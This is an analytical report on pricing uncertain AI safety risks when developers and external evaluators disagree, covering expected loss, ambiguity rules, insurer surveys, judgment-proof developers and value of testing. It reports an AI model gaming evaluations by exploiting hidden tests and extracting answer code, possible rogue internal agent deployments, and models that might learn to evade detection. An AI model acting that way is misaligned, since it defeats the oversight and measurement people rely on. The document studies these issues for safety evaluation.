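# Pricing uncertain safety outcomes when AI developers and external evaluators act strategically

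## What is being priced, and who bears the loss?

Pricing an uncertain safety outcome means turning an estimate of how much harm an AI system might do into a practical response, such as an insurance premium, a safety measure or a postponed launch. The developer, which builds the system and decides whether to release it, makes one estimate. An external evaluator, an outside organisation that tests the system or reviews the developer's safety practices, may make another. The two estimates often differ, and both organisations can gain or lose depending on whose estimate other people believe.

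### What an external evaluation produces

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) uses "evaluation" for any activity that measures or analyses the properties of AI systems and of the organisations operating them. "Verification" means confirming that a specific claim is true, for instance a stated amount of computing power used in training. An audit systematically examines a company's activities, records, technology and claims, and may involve both evaluation and verification.

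One of the main evaluators is METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. Its staff give AI systems long tasks to complete without help, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* The tasks include writing software, exploiting security holes, acquiring resources and speeding up AI research. The staff also look for behaviour that could undermine the tests. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) notes that most outside evaluators have worked through an API, an interface that lets one program send requests to another. They can test the model this way but see very little of the company's own monitoring and security, though in 2026 a few evaluators began working inside developers' offices.

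The developer usually remains free to ignore the result. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, needed six hours of expert work to find a universal jailbreak (a technique for getting around a model's refusals) in OpenAI's GPT-5.5. OpenAI said it had dealt with the problem. The institute could not properly test the final configuration, and OpenAI released the model anyway. Some rules now call for outside scrutiny. Charnock and colleagues cite the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, whose signatories must bring in independent evaluators, and an Illinois law requiring large developers to hire an auditor every year.

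Some results are numbers with a range around them. METR estimated in November 2026 that benchmark scores for Anthropic's Claude models had been rising at 1.9 times their earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* That figure measures speed and does not directly measure the probability of harm. Numerical probabilities of harm are easier to find in surveys than in test results. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts about 24 kinds of risk. The panel's average probability of a catastrophe from dangerous AI capabilities within five years was 21.5%, with an interval of 16.9% to 26.4%, assuming nobody adds further AI-specific precautions. The researchers warn that these figures summarise expert beliefs and are not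 calibrated frequencies.

Developers and evaluators mostly describe harm in words rather than numbers. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) rests on claims that one kind of expected harm is "low" and that one kind of hidden fault is "very unlikely". METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic report on sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 and accepted its rating of "very low but not negligible". METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, gives no probability for its overall finding. METR concluded that AI agents inside these companies could plausibly have started small "rogue deployments", meaning agents running without human knowledge or permission, but could not have made them highly robust.

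Verbal ratings such as "low" are hard to use in a calculation. If an incident would cost $100 billion, a "low" probability of 0.1% and a "low" probability of 1% differ by $900 million in expected loss. Changes in ratings are just as hard to interpret. A commentary titled *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that Anthropic moved one rating from "very low" to "low", which leaves readers to guess whether the risk had doubled or grown tenfold. Two parties can also agree on a rating but disagree about the evidence for it. When METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February report on the risk that AI might automate research, it agreed that the risk was "very low" but found the report's evidence inadequate. METR said it would probably have rejected the conclusion based on that evidence alone, but later test results and the lack of any public report that the model had automated a key field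 persuaded it.

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) argues for numerical models partly because they let people see which step they disagree about. But *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) cautions that a simplified score can close a question too early, and that some harms, such as discrimination, are hard to estimate clearly. It also finds little research explicitly on risk measures for frontier AI, the most capable current systems. A precise-looking 1% may therefore rest on no better evidence than the word "low", although people can at least challenge it.

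### Who gains and who loses

Different people need the estimate for different purposes. *Dark Speculation* (2025) lists insurers who want to price catastrophic exposures, governments that must manage losses across society, and AI firms concerned with their own operational, legal and reputational weak points. Of these, only a government might have reason to count all of the harm.

| Party | Gains from a release | Loses in an incident |
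|---|---|---|
| Developer | Revenue and market position | Compensation, up to what it can pay; reputation |
| Evaluator | Continued access and working relationships with developers | Credibility, if it rated the risk too low |
| Insurer | Premiums | Claims, up to the limit of the policy |
| Public | Use of the system and whatever it improves | Lives, health and property, and any loss that nobody compensates |

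The gain in the evaluator's row need not be a fee. METR accepts no compensation for its risk assessments, though companies have given it access to models and free usage, and it still depends on their goodwill. In its *Frontier Risk Report*, METR acknowledges that the need for good working relationships affected the design of the exercise and smaller judgement calls. In some cases its staff held back an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to the main assessment. This pressure favours leniency, although METR stands by its conclusions and deserves credit for the disclosure.

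Insurance may also cover none of the loss. According to Brundage and colleagues, some insurers exclude AI-related harms altogether because the risks are new, potentially catastrophic and poorly characterised. In those cases, the developer pays what it can and the public bears the rest.

### A worked case

In a hypothetical case, a developer has finished a model whose release is worth $2 billion to it. An external evaluator has tested the model and thinks there is a 20% chance that it is dangerous. The model has a 5% chance of causing a harmful incident if it is dangerous and no chance if it is not. The evaluator therefore estimates the overall probability of an incident as 0.20 × 0.05 = 0.01, or 1%.

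The evaluator is unsure of that figure and gives a range of 0.2% to 5%. The probability would be 5% if the model were certainly dangerous, and 0.2% if the chance of danger were 4% instead of 20%. The developer's estimate is 0.1%.

An incident costs $100 billion, of which the developer can pay at most $20 billion. Safeguards cost $300 million and cut the probability of an incident by 80%, which would lower the evaluator's central estimate from 1% to 0.2%.

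The $100 billion figure is large, but it matches the threshold above which Saeri and colleagues told their panel to treat financial losses as catastrophic. The 1% figure has no similar basis in the literature. The case also simplifies by assuming a single kind of incident with a known cost. *Dark Speculation* points out that for frontier AI nobody can yet list all the relevant events, let alone estimate their costs. The case also leaves out users' gains from the model, which a government weighing the release would want to include.

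Expected loss is the probability of an incident multiplied by its cost. The evaluator estimates a 1% chance of a $100 billion loss, which gives an expected loss of $1 billion, with a range from $200 million to $5 billion. The developer estimates a 0.1% chance, which gives $100 million. The release is worth $2 billion, which falls inside the evaluator's range, so the evaluator can't tell whether the release does more harm than it earns. These expected losses are averages, and the actual loss from this release will be either nothing or $100 billion.

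### Three meanings of "price"

In its most familiar sense, a price is a sum of money, such as a fee, an insurance premium or a fine. Suppose an insurer covers the $20 billion that the developer could have to pay. To cover expected claims, before its own costs and profit, the insurer needs a premium of $200 million if it believes the evaluator and $20 million if it believes the developer.

A price can also be a concession. The developer might install the $300 million safeguards, delay the release and so postpone its $2 billion, or give the evaluator more access. Access costs little cash, but The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that AI companies worry evaluators working on their premises could carry proprietary information to rivals.

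Finally, people sometimes speak of a party's risk tolerance, the probability above which it acts. This is a threshold, not a payment, so a developer that will delay a release above 2% gives up nothing at 1.9%. AI companies seldom express their thresholds as probabilities. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* describes company safety frameworks as built around capability thresholds, which are defined by what a model can do and each have precautions attached.

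An early warning threshold is meant to give warning while the risk is still low, so a model can cross it and still have a low risk rating. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of mid-July 2026 was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. A reader who saw only the rating would not know that they may have crossed it.

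### Hidden knowledge and weak incentives

Private information is something that one party knows and the others cannot observe. In the worked case, the developer knows how it trained the model, and it alone knows whether it really believes its 0.1%. In practice, the parties can differ widely in what they know. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR states that it could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the supporting evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the details could help other developers move faster. That is a reasonable commercial concern, and perhaps a safety one, but the redactions leave the public with conclusions it cannot check. One of those conclusions was unfavourable to the company. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating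 AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR judged that Anthropic's public August report understated how much the company's research was accelerating.

Moral hazard is the tendency to take too little care when somebody else bears part of the loss. Here the developer would pay the whole $300 million for safeguards, but other people would receive four-fifths of the reduction in expected loss. Saeri and colleagues use the term somewhat more broadly, for any situation in which the people most vulnerable to a risk are not those best placed to reduce it. Their experts saw AI this way, judging users and the general public most vulnerable and developers and governments most responsible.

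Adverse selection arises when one side of a deal cannot tell good risks from bad ones, so it offers both the same terms and attracts too many bad ones. An insurer that charged every developer the same premium would mainly attract those who privately knew their models were dangerous. Brundage and colleagues expect something similar in the market for AI systems, where careful developers bear higher costs and less cautious ones can make similar safety claims at lower cost.

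An equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no party can gain by changing only its own strategy. The outcome need not be good. Suppose every developer reports "low" whatever it has found, and insurers have learned to ignore these reports. No developer gains by reporting something else, because insurers would ignore that too, and no insurer gains by using the reports, because they don't depend on what developers found.

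### Beliefs and stakes

The developer and the evaluator in the worked case disagree for two separable reasons. They hold different beliefs about the probability of an incident, if the developer is reporting its belief honestly. They also count different losses, because the developer can lose at most $20 billion while the evaluator counts the full $100 billion. The table shows how much expected loss the safeguards would remove under each combination of probability and loss.

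| Probability of an incident | Counting the developer's $20 billion | Counting the full $100 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% (developer) | $16 million | $80 million |
| 1% (evaluator) | $160 million | $800 million |

The safeguards cost $300 million, so they are worth buying only in the bottom right-hand cell. If the evaluator convinced the developer that the true figure was 1%, but its liability stayed the same, the developer would still have no financial reason to buy them. Nor would it buy them if a law made it liable for the entire loss, even assuming it could pay, as long as it believed the figure was 0.1%. On these numbers, a remedy has to change both the developer's estimate and its share of the loss.

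Beliefs and stakes are harder to separate in practice than in a table. A company that bears a fifth of the loss has a reason to state a low probability, and possibly a reason not to look hard for evidence of a high one. An outsider who hears "0.1%" cannot tell how much the figure reflects the company's honest judgement.

No single model in the literature covers this whole problem. Decision theory covers how one decision-maker values an uncertain loss, and the economics of liability covers people who cannot pay for the harm they do. Other models cover misleading reports, bargaining and repeated dealings, usually separately and with assumptions that are not always compatible. For example, a simple bargaining model in which both sides accept the 1% can show how they might share the cost of the safeguards, but not if the developer can lower its share by insisting on 0.1%.

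## What is an uncertain risk estimate worth to a single decision-maker?

Decision theory begins with one party that bears the whole loss, collects the whole gain and has no opponent. In the worked case, this party could be a public body that owns the model, gains $2 billion from the release and pays the full $100 billion if an incident occurs. It has no reason to distort the evaluator's estimate, because it would only mislead itself.

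### Expected loss and certainty equivalent

At a 1% probability, the body's expected loss is $1 billion. If it is risk neutral, meaning it cares only about averages, it can compare its options by expected value. Releasing the model unchanged is worth $2 billion minus $1 billion, or $1 billion. Safeguards cost $300 million and reduce the expected loss to $200 million, so releasing with them is worth $1.5 billion. Withholding the model is worth nothing. The body should therefore release the model with safeguards. The safeguards are worth their cost at any probability above 0.375%, the point at which removing 80% of the probability saves an expected $300 million.

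Many people and firms would pay more than the expected loss to avoid the risk of a ruinous one. A party's certainty equivalent is the sure loss it finds as bad as the uncertain one. Economists calculate it with a utility function, which gives each outcome a number according to how good or bad the party finds it. One common choice is exponential utility, in which a loss of x dollars has a utility of −e^(x/T), and a smaller T means more caution. T is also called risk tolerance, but here it is a sum of money, not a probability threshold. A party with a T of $10 billion would be roughly indifferent to a coin toss that either won it $10 billion or lost it $5 billion.

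If a party has a probability p of losing L, its expected utility is −(1 − p + p e^(L/T)). A sure loss of C has a utility of −e^(C/T). Setting the two equal and solving for C gives the certainty equivalent:

C = T ln(1 − p + p e^(L/T))

For a party with a T of $10 billion and a 1% chance of losing $20 billion, e^(L/T) is e², or about 7.39. The bracket is then 1.064 and C is about $619 million, compared with an expected loss of $200 million. The safeguards cut the chance of loss to 0.2%, which lowers C to about $127 million, so they are worth $492 million to this party and it should buy them. A risk-neutral party with the same $20 billion at stake would value them at $160 million and decline. With these odds and stakes, a party should buy the safeguards if its T is below about $17 billion.

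The certainty equivalent depends heavily on T when the loss is large. A 1% chance of losing $100 billion has a certainty equivalent of about $54 billion if T is $10 billion, and about $1.05 billion if T is $1 trillion. A large government can spread the loss over many taxpayers, so its certainty equivalent is closer to $1.05 billion, and the public body can reasonably approximate it with the expected loss of $1 billion.

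### When the probability is only a range

Daniel Ellsberg (1961), in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, described a choice between two urns. One holds 50 red balls and 50 black ones, and the other holds 100 red and black balls in an unknown proportion. Many people prefer to draw from the first urn when red wins a prize, and also when black wins the same prize. No single probability of drawing red from the second urn can explain both choices, because the choice for red implies that it is below 50% and the choice for black implies that it is above 50%. These people are avoiding ambiguity, which is uncertainty about the probability itself.

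The evaluator's range of 0.2% to 5% is ambiguous in this sense. Under standard expected-utility theory, a decision-maker would disregard the range and use the best single estimate, 1%. Economists and statisticians have proposed several alternatives that take the range into account.

Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler (1989), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with Non-Unique Prior*, formalised a worst-case rule. The decision-maker keeps a set of probabilities, works out the expected result of each action under every one, and judges the action by its worst expected result. In the worked case, the worst probability is 5%, so releasing the model unchanged has an expected loss of $5 billion, which exceeds the $2 billion gain. With safeguards, the worst probability is 1% and the expected loss is $1 billion, which leaves an expected gain of $700 million after paying for the safeguards. A decision-maker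 following the rule would therefore release with safeguards. The rule's drawback is that the low end of the range has no effect on the price of the risk, so a range of 4.9% to 5% would produce the same $5 billion.

The smooth model, from Peter Klibanoff, Massimo Marinacci and Sujoy Mukerji's *A Smooth Model of Decision Making under Ambiguity* (2005), uses the whole range of probabilities. The decision-maker gives each possible probability a weight, then applies a second layer of caution to the differences between their expected results. Suppose the public body gives a weight of 5/6 to 0.2% and 1/6 to 5%, which keeps the average at 1%. The expected losses are $200 million and $5 billion. The exponential formula, applied to those two figures with an "ambiguity tolerance" in place of T, gives a price of $1.39 billion at a tolerance of $5 billion and $2.16 billion at a tolerance of $2 billion.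 The price falls towards the ordinary $1 billion as the tolerance grows and rises towards the worst-case $5 billion as it shrinks. The weights and the tolerance are hard to choose because testing the AI model cannot reveal either.

Peter Walley (1991), in *Statistical Reasoning with Imprecise Probabilities*, dropped the requirement that an uncertain outcome have one fair price. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (Singh, Rodemann and colleagues, 2026), which uses sets of probabilities to design licences for AI providers, explains the idea through betting. A person has a highest price at which they would buy a gamble and a lowest price at which they would sell it, and the two prices are equal only when the probability is precise. If a contract pays $100 billion when the incident happens, someone who accepts the whole range of 0.2% to 5% would buy it for up to $200 million, sell it for $5 billion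 or more, and do neither at prices in between.

This approach can leave a decision open. Releasing with safeguards earns between $700 million and $1.66 billion across the range, so it is always better than withholding the model. But adding the safeguards could bring anything from a net loss of $140 million to a net gain of $3.7 billion, so the range alone isn't enough to decide whether to buy them.

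| Rule | Price of the risk without safeguards | Price of the risk with safeguards | Choice if no safeguards existed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected loss at 1% | $1 billion | $200 million | Release |
| Worst case | $5 billion | $1 billion | Withhold |
| Smooth model, tolerance of $2 billion | $2.16 billion | $235 million | Withhold |
| Buying and selling prices | $200 million to $5 billion | $40 million to $1 billion | Undecided |

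The first three rules all recommend releasing with safeguards, so in this case having a cheap and effective precaution matters more than which rule is used. The last column shows how far these rules diverge without one.

Economists disagree about whether it is rational to avoid ambiguity. In *The Ambiguity Aversion Literature*, Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein (2009) argued that accepting Ellsberg's choices as rational leads to absurd behaviour, such as turning down free information. They suggested that people make these choices out of habit, because in ordinary life somebody may have rigged the odds. This objection is strong for the single decision-maker considered here, but weaker once another party supplies the estimate and could gain from a low one.

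### A measurement with three values

These rules require a set of probabilities, which a real evaluation may not produce. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same standard setup. In one task, it put exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about hidden tests, and in another it extracted source code that revealed the expected answer.

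The result depends on how the staff score these attempts. Counting them as failures, which is METR's usual method, gives a time horizon of 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours. Counting them as successes gives more than 270 hours. Discarding them removes all the data for several informative long tasks and gives 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours. METR considers none of these figures robust.

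Averaging the three figures would make little sense because they measure different things. The lowest measures what the model achieves within the rules, while the highest measures what it achieves by any available means, which may matter more to someone worried about an AI system breaking out of its restrictions. The worst-case rule would use the 270 hours, but that is well beyond the range the tasks can measure reliably.

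METR still judged that the model's software and research abilities were not significantly beyond the state of the art, and that the model would not enable fully automated AI research. It based this on other benchmark scores supplied by OpenAI and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. That is a sensible use of background evidence, but the evaluation's main measurement therefore contributed little to the finding. Turning any of these figures into a probability of an incident would require a further model of how ability leads to harm.

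### How insurers price vague and conflicting estimates

Insurers routinely put prices on uncertain probabilities. *Insurer Ambiguity and Market Failure* (Kunreuther, Hogarth and Meszaros, 1993) reports surveys of three groups of insurance professionals. The researchers asked each group for "pure" premiums, which exclude administrative costs and profit, on hypothetical risks. The probability was sometimes agreed and sometimes ambiguous, but the best estimate was the same in both cases.

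The first survey went to 1,165 actuaries, of whom 463 gave valid answers. One scenario involved insuring 100,000 computers against a $100 repair each. If a single fault would affect either all the computers or none, the median answer implied a premium of about $1.22 per computer when everyone agreed that the probability was 1%, and about $11 when the 1% was ambiguous. If the faults were independent, ambiguity raised the premium only from about $1.05 to $2. An incident caused by one widely used AI model would resemble the shared fault. The comparison is rough because only 14 to 22 actuaries answered each version.

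The underwriters, who decide whether to offer a policy and at what price, came from 43 of the 190 companies that the researchers approached. They returned 171 questionnaires. One scenario concerned an underground storage tank with a 1% chance of a leak costing $1 million, so the expected loss was $10,000. The 32 underwriters who priced it gave answers that imply these average premiums:

| What the underwriters knew about the tank | Premium |
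|---|---|
| Agreed probability, known loss | $17,500 |
| Agreed probability, uncertain loss | $24,400 |
| Disputed probability, known loss | $27,000 |
| Disputed probability, uncertain loss | $32,300 |

The actuaries' notes suggest how the increases arise. One actuary calculated an expected loss of $1,000, multiplied it by 100/70 and rounded the result up to $1,450. Kunreuther and colleagues warn that an underwriter who doesn't know about such an adjustment may raise the price again for the same uncertainty.

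The third survey covered reinsurers, who insure insurance companies. Only 9% of them replied, so the researchers added interviews. Reinsurers said they would probably still write a policy when experts disagreed about the probability, perhaps at a higher price. They tended to refuse at any price when they suspected that something important was missing or doubted the quality of the information. A developer that withholds test results may therefore be unable to get insurance, whereas sharing the results and disputing their meaning may only raise the price.

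Aversion to ambiguity also depends on how likely the loss is. In earlier experiments reported in *Risk, Ambiguity, and Insurance* (Hogarth and Kunreuther, 1989), people were averse to ambiguity when losses were unlikely, but less so as the probability rose. The effect should therefore be strongest for estimates of rare AI incidents. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes how insurers of AI systems now also cover some kinds of risk and exclude others.

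The developer and the evaluator most closely resemble two experts who are each confident but disagree. In *Is Imprecise Knowledge Better than Conflicting Expertise?*, Cabantous, Hilton and colleagues (2011) compared this kind of disagreement with the case where both experts give the same range. They asked 80 insurance professionals in the United States to price cover for homes against fire, flood and hurricane, with each loss costing $100,000. Two modelling firms supplied the probabilities. In one version both firms said 1%, in another both gave a range of 0.5% to 2%, and in the third one firm said 0.5% and the other 2%.

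| Average one-year premium (geometric mean) | Both firms say 1% | Both say 0.5% to 2% | One says 0.5%, the other 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fire | $1,137 | $1,614 | $1,479 |
| Flood | $1,342 | $1,620 | $1,758 |
| Hurricane | $1,369 | $1,549 | $1,765 |
| All three | $1,281 | $1,596 | $1,668 |

Both kinds of ambiguity raised premiums by a statistically significant amount. Overall, premiums were 4.5% higher for conflict than for a shared range, but this difference was not significant. For fire, they were 8% lower for conflict, a difference just inside the usual threshold for significance.

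Some of the increase may come from averaging the two probabilities. The midpoint of 0.5% and 2% is 1.25%, which gives an expected loss of $1,250 instead of $1,000. Using that midpoint, the average premium is 1.28 times the expected loss for both the shared range and the agreed 1%. Cabantous and colleagues tried to correct for this but subtracted $1,125 instead of $1,250, so their corrected figures overstate the effect. Median premiums still suggest some aversion to uncertainty, especially when it comes from disagreement. They were $1,000 for the agreed 1%, $1,500 for the range and $1,925 for the disagreement.

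Disagreement also affected what the insurers thought of the experts. In the fire scenario, 44% agreed that at least one firm had done its work poorly when the two firms' estimates conflicted, against 15% when both estimated 1%. The flood and hurricane scenarios showed no significant difference. The researchers suggest that insurers expect experts to agree about house fires because plenty of claims data exist. AI incidents have no comparable record, so disagreement about them is weak evidence of either side's incompetence.

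The method of averaging matters even more in the worked case, where the estimates of 0.1% and 1% are ten times apart. Their ordinary average is 0.55%, while their geometric mean, the square root of their product, is about 0.32%. The safeguards are worth buying if the risk is above 0.375%, so a public body that trusted both estimates equally would buy them if it used the ordinary average but not if it used the geometric mean.

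### The value of an evaluation

An evaluation is worth paying for only if its result could change what the decision-maker does. Its value is the expected outcome of deciding with the information, minus the expected outcome of the best decision without it.

Without a test, the public body's best decision is to release with safeguards, which is worth $1.5 billion. A perfect test would reveal whether the model is dangerous. If the model is safe, which has an 80% probability, the body can skip the safeguards and earn the full $2 billion. If it is dangerous, an incident has a 5% probability, which safeguards reduce to 1%. Releasing with safeguards is then worth $0.7 billion, which is the $2 billion benefit minus $0.3 billion for the safeguards and $1 billion in expected incident losses. That is still better than withholding. The expected value with the test is 0.8 × $2 billion + 0.2 × $0.7 billion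 = $1.74 billion, so the test is worth $240 million.

All of that value comes from not buying safeguards for a safe model. The body would have bought them for a dangerous model anyway, so the test prevents no incidents. If the body had wrongly planned to release without safeguards, the same test would have improved its expected result by $740 million.

A more realistic test might catch 90% of dangerous models and never raise a false alarm, so it would sound an alarm 18% of the time. The other 82% of the time, the result is clean, and the chance that the model is dangerous falls from 20% to 2.4%. The probability of an incident is then about 0.12%, low enough for the body to skip the safeguards. Skipping them saves $300 million each time, or $246 million on average across all tests. But 2% of the time the body releases a dangerous model without protection, which adds $4 billion of expected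 loss each time, or $80 million on average. The test is therefore worth $166 million, and it is worth buying at any lower price, although using it raises the expected harm from incidents.

Missed dangers reduce a test's value more than false alarms do. A 10% miss rate takes $74 million off the value of a perfect test, while a 10% false-alarm rate takes off $24 million. If the test catches fewer than about 68% of dangerous models, it is worth nothing, because the body should keep the safeguards even after a clean result.

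Evaluators often don't know this detection rate. METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had detected and reported overt misbehaviour by GPT-5.6 Sol, since that suggested OpenAI would also notice something worse. If later models show much less misbehaviour, METR could become more worried, because those models may have learned to avoid detection. Passing a test that such a model can fool would not justify removing any safeguards.

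These values also depend on the decision rule and on whose loss counts. A body that follows the worst-case rule would pay nothing for the perfect test, because in its worst case the model is certainly dangerous and needs safeguards with or without the test. A developer that can lose only $20 billion would value the test less than society does.

### Extreme losses

The worked case caps losses at $100 billion. In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009), Martin Weitzman studied losses with no upper limit. His "dismal theorem" states that, under certain assumptions, society should be willing to give up an unlimited amount now to secure a little extra consumption in the future.

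A simplified example shows how a calculation like this can give an infinite expected loss. Suppose there is a 1% chance that a catastrophe cuts consumption from 1 to 1/2, a 0.5% chance that it cuts it to 1/4, a 0.25% chance that it cuts it to 1/8, and so on. If the utility of consumption c is −1/c, the losses in utility are 1, 3, 7, 15 and so on, roughly doubling each time the probability halves. Each step adds at least 0.01 to the expected loss, and the steps never end, so the total is infinite even though the chance of any catastrophe is only 2%.

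Weitzman's result holds only if the probabilities of worse and worse outcomes fall slowly, which statisticians call a fat tail, and the pain of losing consumption grows without limit. He argued that fat tails are hard to avoid because people must estimate the spread of possible outcomes from limited data. He did not take the infinity literally and suggested limiting it with a value for human survival, but the answer then depends on that value.

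In *The Economics of Tail Events with an Application to Climate Change*, William Nordhaus (2011) replied that the theorem holds only under restrictive conditions and that people don't behave as though tiny risks of ruin deserved unlimited spending. In *Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy*, Robert Pindyck (2011) showed that if the pain of losing consumption has a limit, a fat tail need not justify more spending than a thin one. These objections defeat the case for unlimited spending, but the amount worth spending can still depend mostly on outcomes that nobody has observed.

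In *The A.I. Dilemma*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2023) asks how large a one-off risk of extinction would be worth accepting in exchange for much faster economic growth. He keeps the loss from extinction finite by treating it as the loss of everyone's remaining life and giving each life a finite value. US agencies use about $10 million per life. The acceptable risk depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer, which Jones represents with γ. At a γ of 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same utility, while at 2 or more, utility approaches a ceiling.

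| γ | Growth of 10% a year | Immediate infinite consumption | Growth of 10% a year and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93.4% | 57.2% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29.0% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

The percentages are the highest acceptable risks of extinction when the alternative is ordinary growth of 2% a year. When γ is 2 or 3, even infinite wealth justifies only a small risk, but longer lives justify a large one because the gain and the loss are then both in lives. Jones notes that the model leaves out spending on safety and the option of waiting until the risk falls. An extension published online, *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’: An Extension for EAs and a Summary for Non-economists*, adds both a pause for safety work and growth without advanced AI. Allowing for that growth weakens the case for accepting high risks.

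Jones (2025) calculates how much to spend on safety in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*. His main example assumes a 1% risk of extinction, arriving once after ten years. Spending can remove at most half of this risk, and spending a full year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. With γ at 2 and no weight on future generations, the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for the decade, which lowers the risk to 0.67%. Shulman and Thornley, in *Longtermism’s Limited Role*, agree that ordinary cost-benefit analysis supports much more spending on catastrophic risks without appealing to distant generations.

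Little evidence supports the assumption about how well spending works, so Jones ran 10 million simulations with varied assumptions, letting the extinction risk range from 0% to 2%. The best spending level averaged 8.1% of GDP but was zero in a third of the simulations. Each simulation calculates the best spending for someone who already knows the true risk and how well spending works. A government has to choose one budget before it knows either, so the average is not itself a recommended budget.

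Even when a risk is small, its exact probability can affect whether any spending is worthwhile. If the risk in Jones's main example were 0.1% instead of 1%, the best amount to spend would fall from 15.8% of GDP to nothing. The developer's and evaluator's risk estimates in the worked case also differ by a factor of ten, though the potential loss is far smaller.

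## Why do the parties put different prices on the same estimate?

In the worked case, a developer that accepts the evaluator's 1% estimate still has no financial reason to buy the safeguards, because it counts only a fifth of the loss. The gap between the developer and society depends on the probability at which the safeguards become worth buying for each of them.

### The probability at which safeguards pay

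The safeguards cut the probability of an incident by 80%, so on average they save 0.8 × p × L, where p is the probability and L is the loss that the buyer counts. If they cost K, they are worth buying when p is above this threshold:

p* = K / (0.8 × L)

For society, L is $100 billion, so the threshold is 0.375%, the same as for the public body that owned the model. The developer can lose at most $20 billion, so its threshold is $0.3 billion divided by $16 billion, or 1.875%. At any probability between the two, including the evaluator's 1%, society wants the safeguards and the developer refuses them. More testing that confirmed the 1% would not change the developer's best choice, but at that probability the developer would buy the safeguards if it had more than $37.5 billion to lose.

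This assumes that the developer is risk neutral. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) describes firms as typically risk neutral, but a developer sufficiently afraid of losing $20 billion would buy the safeguards at 1%.

The two sides also value testing differently. At 1%, the developer's best plan without a test is to release the model unprotected, which is worth $2 billion minus $200 million, or $1.8 billion. With a perfect test, the developer would learn 80% of the time that the model is safe and keep the full $2 billion. The other 20% of the time, it would learn that the model is dangerous and buy safeguards, which would cut its expected loss from $1 billion to $200 million. After paying for them, it would expect to earn $1.5 billion. The average with the test is $1.9 billion, so the test is worth $100 million to the developer, compared with $240 million to a public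 body that owned the model.

The public body would use the test to skip safeguards on a safe model, while the developer would use it to add safeguards to a dangerous one. Since the developer makes the decision, society gains $740 million from the test, as much as it would if a public body had wrongly planned to release the model without safeguards. A test that cost $200 million would be well worth buying for society, but the developer would not pay for it. A developer that still believed the 0.1% figure would think the model had only a 2% chance of being dangerous, and would pay at most $10 million.

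### The judgment-proof problem

A party is judgment-proof if it cannot pay for all the harm it may cause. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) shows that such a party takes too little care, engages in too much of the risky activity and has too little reason to buy liability insurance.

All three appear in the worked case. The developer refuses safeguards that society wants. If no safeguards existed, it would release the model at any probability below 10%, because its expected loss would be less than the $2 billion it earns, whereas society would want it to stop at 2%. At a 1% probability, the developer's own expected loss is only $200 million, but insurance for the full $100 billion would cost at least $1 billion, most of which would pay for protecting other people.

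These figures assume strict liability, under which a developer pays for the harm it causes even if it was careful. Under a negligence rule, it pays only if it failed to take reasonable care. If the developer knew that a court would accept the safeguards as reasonable care, buying them would remove all of its expected liability instead of four-fifths. Its threshold would then fall from 1.875% to 1.5%, still above the evaluator's estimate.

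Friedman (2025), in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, separates two failures that follow from limited assets: companies have too little reason to prevent harm, and victims go without compensation. He doubts that any single AI company could pay for the worst cases, which he compares with Hurricane Katrina (an estimated $125 billion of damage) and the coronavirus pandemic (an estimated $16 trillion in costs to the United States). However, Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle* reports that the biggest developers could cover many liabilities from their own resources. A developer with $20 billion therefore has every reason to worry about a smaller claim, such as a $1 billion lawsuit.

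According to Hindustan Times, some industry officials have called for the US government to provide a liability backstop. This would make the problem worse. If the government paid everything above $10 billion, the developer in the worked case would count only half as much loss, and its threshold would double to 3.75%. Trout calls this effect "charity hazard".

### How competition raises the cost of delay

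Installing safeguards takes time as well as money, and rivals can use that time to win customers. Friedman argues that the first company to market with a very capable model may gain a disproportionate market share and easier access to capital. Each company then has a reason to cut corners, even if all of them would prefer to slow down. He cites Elon Musk, who said he had dragged his feet on AI and humanoid robots until he decided they were coming whether or not he took part.

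Suppose the safeguards delay the release and the developer loses $200 million of business to a rival. The safeguards now cost the developer $500 million in total. Society loses much less, because customers still get a similar product from the rival. If the rival's model is equally safe, most of the $200 million moves from one company to another.

| Who decides | Cost of safeguards and delay | Loss counted | Threshold |
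|---|---|---|---|
| Society | $300 million | $100 billion | 0.375% |
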